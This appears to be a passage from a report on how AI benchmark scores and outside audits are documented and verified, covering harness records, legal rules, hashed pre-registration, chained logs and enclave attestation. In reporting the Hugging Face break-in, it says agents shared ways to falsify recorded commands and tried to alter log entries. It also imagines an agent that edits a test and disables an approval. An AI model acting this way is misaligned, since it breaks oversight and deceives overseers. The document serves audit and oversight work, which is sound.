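| ARC Prize Community | Mostly the submitter | Reviews entries lightly and verifies few scores |
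| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | The submitter | Has an AI judge read the transcript of every passing run |
| Arena | Visitors to the site, by voting | Retests a model if the released version turns out to differ |

ARC Prize's rules for its Verified leaderboard are the most open of the four. It publishes its testing code and a settings file for each model that gives the reasoning levels, token limits and any tools. It also publishes outputs, costs and task scores for its two older benchmarks, and replays of every game for ARC-AGI-3. If it leaves out a reasoning level because of technical problems, it promises to explain why.

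Outside developers who want a place on the Verified leaderboard must publish their whole solution, including the harness. ARC Prize reviews the code and reruns it on hidden tasks. It accepts the result if the public and hidden scores are close enough, which for ARC-AGI-3 means within 15 points. That margin is generous because ARC Prize expects scores to be higher on the hidden games than on the public ones. A hidden score 14 points below the public score would pass, even though it would suggest that the developer had tuned the system to the public games.

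ARC Prize's policy limits each run on the semi-private set to $10,000, but all twelve GPT-6 Astra runs cost $17,000 or more. Either ARC Prize made an exception or the policy is out of date.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* accepts self-reported scores on public tasks. Entries must be general-purpose and reproducible, but ARC Prize says it can't confirm that the scores are authentic. Three entries report 99% or more on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, at costs ranging from $400 to $2,986. The table describes each harness but has no column for the model, whereas ARC Prize's main results page omits the harness.

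### What METR saw

Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR, an outside evaluator, the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safeguards. It also provided the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up the Codex harness, and answers to a questionnaire about risk.

OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post, with an informal understanding that it would check only for confidential information and leave the conclusions alone. METR was free to publish anything that relied only on information that is now public, but OpenAI could legally have blocked a conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

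A favourable report is weaker evidence if the company can block unfavourable findings, even when it doesn't use that power. METR reduces the problem by publishing the terms, so readers can take them into account.

METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 under a similar arrangement with Anthropic. It received no payment and worked through the API, with extra information from a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

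METR made these observations in September, about seven weeks before the model's release. It later published a separate assessment of AI research at Anthropic, based on much more internal information. There it calls the version it tested "Model 3 Early", which suggests that Anthropic may have trained the model further before releasing it. To apply METR's findings to the public version, a reader would need to know what changed.

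In 2025, Anthropic asked METR to review a report on the risk that its models would sabotage people's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. This let METR see what the public version left out.

### Six days at OpenAI

In August 2026, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had unusually deep access to OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face break-in. Wijk and colleagues describe the terms in detail:

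- **Scope:** the two sides agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why. OpenAI asked for one of them, on whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans for fixing the problem were out of scope.
- **Time:** OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited the researchers back twice, for a total of six days.
- **Data:** they received about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.
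- **Limits:** they could not search OpenAI's systems directly or query the main model involved, though they could ask for more data.
- **Money:** they took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free API credits. They estimate that they used about $400,000 worth.
- **Publication:** OpenAI could remove any non-public information. The researchers could describe the scope and terms, and a statement at the top of the report tells readers whether important redactions remained unexplained.

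OpenAI chose the data, so the researchers needed to check whether anything important was missing. The first batch of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of intrusion, which would make intrusion look more common than it was. In the last period, OpenAI added an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The researchers then picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript each one came from. They concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

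Comparing two separate records of the same events is a good check for any audit that relies on a company's records, but it can't detect material the company has removed from both.

Even with this access, the three researchers could not read everything, because many transcripts were millions of tokens long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to search and summarise the transcripts. That model was involved in the break-in, and the researchers couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They caught several errors and expect that others remain. They think a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of those errors, so extra time might have improved the audit more than extra data.

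Developers report other outside tests in their own documents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, and on the institute's assessment of how easily people can monitor the model. By contrast, Anthropic itself ran most of the evaluations in the Claude Fable 5.1 card.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to document their testing and its results. For the most powerful models, Annex XI also requires a detailed description of the evaluation strategy, including the criteria and metrics. Companies must give this documentation to regulators on request, but they don't have to publish it.

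Annex IV of the act comes closer to a pipeline audit. It requires test logs and signed, dated test reports for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. This documentation also goes to regulators, and developers don't have to produce it for a general-purpose model just because they announce a benchmark score. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* compares the EU act with laws in Colorado and South Korea, and concludes that none of them prescribes a shared record of the harness.

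The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more specific. Companies can sign it voluntarily to help show that they comply with the act, though Meta declined to do so in 2025. Three of its commitments bear directly on the pipeline:

- **Elicitation:** tests for severe risks must use methods at least as good as those a realistic misuser would have. They must also match the way the company expects people to use the model, including an equivalent harness and tools.
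- **External evaluators:** qualified independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find suitable evaluators.
- **Samples:** the company's report to the EU's AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The office can ask for more.

Five samples are enough to show what a test looks like but not to find rare problems. If a model cheats in 5% of runs, five random transcripts have only a 23% chance of including a case. At the 15% rate in Dreadnode's baseline runs, the chance is about 56%.

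California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much third parties took part before it releases a new frontier model. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about those risks. It doesn't require the developer to publish the prompts, harness or transcripts behind the assessments, and it doesn't cover ordinary coding scores.

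New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Auditors could examine the pipeline if they can inspect individual test runs. If they check only whether a company followed its own safety framework, they might not read any transcripts.

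Voluntary standards cover some of what the laws leave out. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a draft guide, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, on how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluation organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluator's independence, access and transparency. It could help readers judge an arrangement such as METR's, but it doesn't cover scores that a company produces by itself.

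## What record should an evaluator demand with a score?

With any score, an evaluator should ask for the exact model version, the versions of the harness, tasks and grader, and the number of attempts. What else to ask for depends on the claim. A company that claims its model is better than another needs to give these details for both models. If it claims that a model can't do something, it also needs evidence that someone tried hard to make the model succeed. Researchers have proposed several templates for a provenance record, but the ones for harnesses leave out some of these basics.

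### What the templates cover

Zhang and colleagues want every agent benchmark submission to include a Harness Card, a form that covers seven layers: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability, verification and governance. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, divide the harness into eight components and add fields for the model and for changes during a run.

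| Question | Harness Card | Eight-component specification |
|---|---|---|
| Which model ran? | No field | Exact version, for each role |
| What standing instructions did it have? | No field | Sources, loading order and when they apply |
| What could it remember? | Window size, compression, retrieval, stored memory | How the harness builds, stores and shortens context |
| Which tools did it have? | List, description style, error format | List and versioned descriptions |
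| When did it retry or stop? | Retry, stopping and rollback rules | Stopping policy, retries, time limits |
| What could it reach, and what needed approval? | Sandbox and permissions, in separate layers | Sandbox and permissions, in separate fields |
| What checked its work before submission? | Parser, tests, self-checks | Checks, what triggers them and who verifies |
| What changed during the run? | No field | Starting state, each change, final state |
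| How many attempts were there, and which counted? | No field | No field |
| How did the grader work? | Only the evaluation's entry point | No field |

Someone could therefore complete a Harness Card without naming the model or saying that the score was the best of 20 attempts. In Zhang and colleagues' own example, the card for their full harness has seven lines, while the table they consider detailed enough to reproduce the experiment has 25 rows. Neither includes the limit of 4,096 tokens per reply, which may have lowered the scores. They list that limit separately, with the API settings.

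Both templates separate the sandbox, which limits what an agent can reach, from permissions, which determine what it may do without asking. An agent that never leaves its sandbox can still delete the user's work inside it, so a reader needs to know about both. According to Gertler and colleagues, HarnessCard, an earlier template with a similar name, combines them in a single governance field. It also describes the harness only once, at publication.

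A single description may not be enough, because some agents can edit their own tools and settings. Gertler and colleagues imagine an agent that changes a test so that it accepts incomplete work, gives a new tool permission to write files, and switches off the approval that tool needed. Each change might look minor, but together they give the agent more power and weaken the checks on it. They therefore specify five records: the harness as released, the parts that may change, the configuration at the start of the run, every important change, and the configuration at the end. The record of each change must include the old and new values, who requested it, who authorised it and how long it lasted. In their worked example, based on Claude Code's documentation, the product doesn't produce the last three records itself, though its logs allow a partial reconstruction.

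An evaluator could attach a harness description to any of three broader reporting schemes. STREAM is a standard for how developers report tests of dangerous capabilities, starting with chemical and biological ones. Audit Cards describe the circumstances of an evaluation, such as who the auditors were, what access they had and who reviewed their work. Every Eval Ever is a shared data format for results from many evaluators.

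Companies may object that their prompts and harness designs are trade secrets. Gertler and colleagues reply that a company can publish a description and a hash, and show the originals only to authorised reviewers. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the hash. This works only if the company keeps the originals, since nobody can recover a prompt from its hash.

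Zhu and colleagues would rather use one fixed harness for all model comparisons than have each evaluator describe a different one. But a fixed harness still needs a record, because it has to adapt its tools to the different kinds of tool description that companies' APIs accept.

The maintainers of a harness may also revise it. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a new default system prompt that explicitly invites the model to carry notes forward. ARC Prize did not retest the six models already tested, because it estimated the cost at $40,000. Those six were therefore tested with a less helpful prompt than later models, on a benchmark where memory matters a great deal. A reader who knows only that all the scores come from ARC Prize's own harness wouldn't know about this difference.

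### The minimum for each kind of claim

For each kind of claim, the table lists the rival explanations and the facts that would rule them out. These facts are additions to a record that already includes the basics.

| Claim | What else could explain the result | What the record must add |
|---|---|---|
| **Correctness:** this answer is right | Nothing that matters to the claim | Only an independent check of the answer; even the basics are unnecessary |
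| **Attribution:** this model produced the result | A second model, human help, a leaked answer | Every model that answered, all human input, the full context, network access and the transcript |
| **Comparison:** model A is better than model B | A better harness, a larger budget, more attempts, different tasks, luck | For both models: system prompt, effort setting, budget, rule for choosing the reported run, failed requests and margin of error |
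| **Generalisation:** it will do as well elsewhere | Familiar or hand-picked tasks, a harness tuned to them | How the evaluator chose the tasks, every failure, the dates of the tasks and training data, and results on tasks nobody used for tuning |
| **Absence:** it can't or won't do this | A poor harness, too little time, refusals, broken tasks, too few runs | The harnesses and prompts tried, the score at each budget, the number of runs, refusals and crashes, and proof that the set-up allows a pass |

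OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra shows why evaluators need a list of the models that produced a score. It lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 58.1% on HealthBench Professional, a medical test. A footnote explains that Claude Opus 5 answered whenever Fable refused, so the score belongs to the two models together.

The same table shows that a company can disclose a harness and still gain an advantage from it. On FrontierCode, which penalises unrequested changes to code, GPT-6 Astra scored 64.5% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 63.6%. OpenAI had told Astra to avoid "unrelated cleanup and unnecessary complexity". Fable's score matches Anthropic's published one, which came from runs without any such instruction. OpenAI says it based the wording on Codex's own instructions and did not optimise it for the test. Even if that is true, Astra led by only 0.9 points, so the instruction alone could have decided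 which model came first.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure may not stop developers from choosing a harness to flatter their model. If a company tries 20 harnesses and publishes a perfect card for the best one, selection inflates the score, as it does for the best of 27 private models on Chatbot Arena. The record should therefore list every configuration the company tried. A better safeguard is to choose the harness on one set of tasks and report the score on another. For comparisons, Zhang and colleagues recommend running at least two models in each of at least two harnesses. That shows whether one model's lead holds when the harness changes, though two harnesses are a small sample.

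Evidence of elicitation should show that the score is close to the best the model can do. If doubling the token budget raises the score from 20% to 30%, the evaluator hasn't found the model's limit, and neither score supports a claim that the model can't do the remaining tasks. If two further doublings change nothing, the claim is stronger, though a different harness might still raise the score. The evaluator should also show that some system can pass the test in the same set-up. A known correct solution can rule out a broken grader, and another model's success can rule out a harness that doesn't work at all.

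When the claim is that a model *won't* do something, the number of runs matters most. If a model misbehaves in none of 30 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 9.5%. Companies don't always report the sample size. The Next Web reports that two Stanford researchers found that the GPT-6 Astra system card didn't include the number of items in OpenAI's internal hallucination test.

### A record for GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%

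ARC Prize publishes more about its tests than most evaluators do, so GPT-6 Astra's best ARC-AGI-3 score is a good case for seeing how complete a public record can be. The table below draws on ARC Prize's announcement and policies and on OpenAI's launch post.

| Field | What is public | What is missing or hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, sold through the API as "gpt-6-astra" | Whether ARC Prize tested exactly the version that OpenAI released |
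| Harness | Provider Adapter, from ARC Prize's public code | The announcement doesn't give the version of the code |
| System prompt | ARC Prize's prompt, in the same code | Any text that OpenAI's servers add |
| Context | The harness keeps private reasoning and compacts long conversations | **The private reasoning, which even ARC Prize can't see** |
| Tools | None, unless the public configuration file lists them | – |
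| Environment | 55 semi-private games | The games themselves |
| Leak protection | OpenAI must agree not to retain any test data | Outside proof that it didn't, and whether it trained on similar games |
| Grader | Public formula and human baseline | – |
| Attempts | One run at each of six effort levels in each of two harnesses, all reported | How much the score varies between repeat runs |
| Transcript | Replays of the model's moves | Parts of long replies |
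| Cost | $18,817 at list prices | Why ARC Prize accepted a run above its $10,000 limit |

Some of these gaps would be easy to fill. OpenAI attributes the score to its "responses API harness", while ARC Prize calls the harness the Provider Adapter. The descriptions match, so the two names almost certainly refer to the same harness, but a code version would settle it. ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)* explains that the harness retries invalid structured replies and trims long outputs and reasoning to keep each upload under 16 kilobytes. The complete replies stay in the tester's local files, so ARC Prize could keep them and show them to an auditor.

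The private reasoning is the most important gap in the record. If OpenAI had somehow trained on the hidden games, Astra could have recalled the solutions in its private reasoning without anyone outside the company noticing. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the typical successful human, but that could mean either that it learned quickly or that it already knew the rules.

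The other public results make a leak unlikely. Memorised solutions should also have helped Astra in the Standard harness, but it scored only 62.7% there on the same games. Its visible notes from that harness also show that it recorded rules and revised plans as it played. This is good evidence that Astra can learn unfamiliar games of this kind. The record contains no comparable evidence about other kinds of task.

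A record should also include a dated list of corrections. According to The Next Web, the draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%. That is the result at maximum effort, and the result at high effort is 99.9%. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any effort level, which probably explains the change to 99.9%, but readers shouldn't have to infer the reason.

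Fortune found changes to five other results by comparing archived copies of the launch post. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI said that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch and suggested that companies should have to explain any revision. That would take little effort and would help readers distinguish a corrected mistake from a rerun that gave a better score.

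### Checking whether the record is true

A company can fill in every field and still be wrong or dishonest. The most direct check is for the evaluator to rerun the test, though not necessarily on every task. Suppose a company claims 80% on a large benchmark and an evaluator reruns 50 tasks chosen at random. If the true rate is 60%, the evaluator has about a 90% chance of getting a result clearly below the claim. If the true rate is 75%, the chance is only about 16%, so a small rerun can expose a large exaggeration but will probably miss a modest one.

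The cost of a rerun varies widely. Zhang and colleagues' whole grid of 1,800 attempts at coding tasks cost $215.79, or about 12 cents per attempt. At that price, a small research group could run their two-by-two comparison twice on 100 tasks for about $96. Astra's 99.9% run, by contrast, cost about $342 per game. Requiring a rerun for every score would therefore exclude small groups from some benchmarks. Leaderboards could instead rerun a random sample of entries, plus any that would take first place.

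Small groups may also object to the paperwork. Gertler and colleagues recommend generating the record automatically from the harness's configuration, which saves work and keeps the record current. But an agent that can change its own settings may also be able to change the program that reports them, so they want that program kept where the agent can't modify it.

**Publishing hashes before the test** can show that nobody changed the tasks, harness or scoring plan afterwards. The evaluator publishes the hashes, runs the test and later reveals the files, so anyone can recompute the hashes and compare them. If the tasks have to stay secret, an auditor can do this in private. If a file is very short, such as a single letter from A to D, a reader can work out its contents by hashing every possibility and seeing which one matches. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing it prevents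 this.

A matching hash proves that a file is unchanged, but not that the evaluator used it. A company could also register hashes for 20 plans and reveal only the one that gave the best result. A public register with one entry per planned test would make the other 19 visible.

**Signed logs** protect the record of the run itself. In a common design, each entry's hash also depends on the previous one:

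*h*ᵢ = Hash(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the new entry and *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the hash of everything before it. If someone alters entry 10, every hash from the tenth onwards changes. The system that keeps the log signs the latest hash and sends it to an outside party at regular intervals, so nobody can rewrite the whole chain undetected.

A chained log would not have prevented the tampering that investigators found after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, because it protects old entries but doesn't stop false ones from being recorded. Gertler and colleagues note that OpenAI's agents shared ways to make a recorded command differ from the one that ran. Some agents also tried to alter earlier entries, but the investigators did not establish that any had succeeded.

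Comparing records from separate systems can expose false entries. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept three records of each run: the agent's steps, logs from the services it used, and a snapshot of what it left behind. The agent couldn't see the tools that collected this evidence. If an agent's transcript shows that it sent an email but the mail server has no record of one, an auditor knows something is wrong. On the paper's 300 tasks, a plain AI judge missed 44% of the safety violations that the full grading system found. This comparison treats the full system's findings as correct, so it doesn't count violations that both missed.

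### Attestation by trusted hardware

Sometimes the company won't release its model and the auditor won't release the test questions. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the test inside an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner can't read. A chip in the computer can sign a statement about which software is running there, which is called attestation. The scheme works as follows:

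1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and questions.
2. The enclave starts from a public software image and creates a pair of encryption keys. The chip signs a statement that contains the public key and a fingerprint of the software.
3. The company and the auditor each check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the approved software. The company then encrypts its model for the enclave, and the auditor does the same with the test.
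4. The enclave decrypts both, computes their hashes and runs the test. It releases only the overall result.
5. The chip signs a statement that links the result to the hashes of the model and test, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.
6. When people later use the model, it runs in an enclave that accepts only a model with a matching hash. Each reply comes with a signed statement that links the prompt, the reply, the model and its test result.

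If every reply comes with a proof of which model produced it, and users check the proofs, a company can't test one model and then serve another. Statistical tests of model identity can only show that a substitution is likely or unlikely.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarisation and toxic replies.

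| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy on the knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, ordinary processor | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Same number of processor cores, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Graphics processor, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave roughly doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine. Most of the rest came from using an ordinary processor. Schnabl and colleagues give the overall cost as 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but by the prices in their table, that ratio excludes the enclave, and including it raises the ratio to about 48. At the measured speed, one machine would take more than six days to process a million tokens, compared with less than an hour and a half on the graphics processor, so the prototype is too slow for long agent tests. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves on graphics processors to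 reduce the extra cost to about five times, but they did not build one.

A purely mathematical proof can also show that a particular model produced an answer, without requiring trust in a chip. According to Schnabl and colleagues, such proofs are orders of magnitude slower.

Even a fast version of the scheme would leave several things unproved:

- **That the hardware is secure.** Everyone has to trust its maker, which in the prototype is Amazon. Researchers have broken other companies' enclaves. Running the test on several makers' hardware makes a false result harder to produce, but a flaw in any one of them could then leak the model or the questions.
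- **That the full model behaves like the tested one.** The prototype could hold only a compressed copy. The scheme can prove that the copy came from the original, but not that both would get the same score. The accuracy gap in the table is partly due to compression.
- **That the test is any good.** A signature on a result from a faulty grader is just as valid as one on a result from a sound grader. If the questions are secret, the public has to rely on the auditor and regulator to have checked them.
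- **That the model tried its best.** The enclave records what the model did under the chosen prompt. It can't show that a better prompt would have failed too, or that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.
- **That outside information was accurate.** An enclave could attest the code of an agent's harness, but if the agent searches the web, the signature doesn't show whether the pages were correct or contained the answers.

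The scheme therefore helps most with attribution and with part of a comparison, because it fixes the model, test code and questions. It helps much less with a claim of absence, where most of the doubt is about elicitation.

### Confidential access and its limits

Full publication would expose trade secrets and private test questions, and hardware can't yet handle the largest models cheaply. A practical compromise is to give different people different levels of access. The public gets the basic record, the number of attempts, and a list of what the company withheld. Independent auditors see the prompts, transcripts, and failed runs under a confidentiality agreement, and regulators can demand the originals.

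Auditing a random sample of saved reasoning could help fill the gap in Astra's record. METR read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning under a non-disclosure agreement, so OpenAI can make it available. For a future ARC-AGI-3 test, OpenAI could save the reasoning from each of the 55 games and publish a hash of each file. ARC Prize would then choose ten games at random, and an auditor would read those files and check them against the hashes, so OpenAI couldn't edit a file undetected after learning it was in the sample. If five of the 55 files contained evidence of a leaked solution, a sample of ten would include at least one of them about 65% of the time. The auditor would still have to trust that OpenAI saved the real reasoning, unless separate hardware recorded it.

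Confidential access fails if the company controls too much of the process. The company can invite only friendly auditors, choose which transcripts they read, or block publication of what they find, as OpenAI's agreement with METR would have allowed in some circumstances. An agreement can reduce these risks by letting the auditor choose the transcripts and publish a conclusion without the confidential details. The public record should also state whether the company removed anything from the report, because readers may otherwise assume a short report means the auditor found nothing.

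Each extra reviewer also makes a leak of private test questions more likely. ARC Prize limits this risk by sharing its most secret games with only a few trusted parties, but then fewer people can check the results. Small research groups may not get access, since companies have little reason to negotiate with them. For those groups, a public version number and 50 randomly chosen reruns may be more useful than a detailed record they aren't allowed to read.
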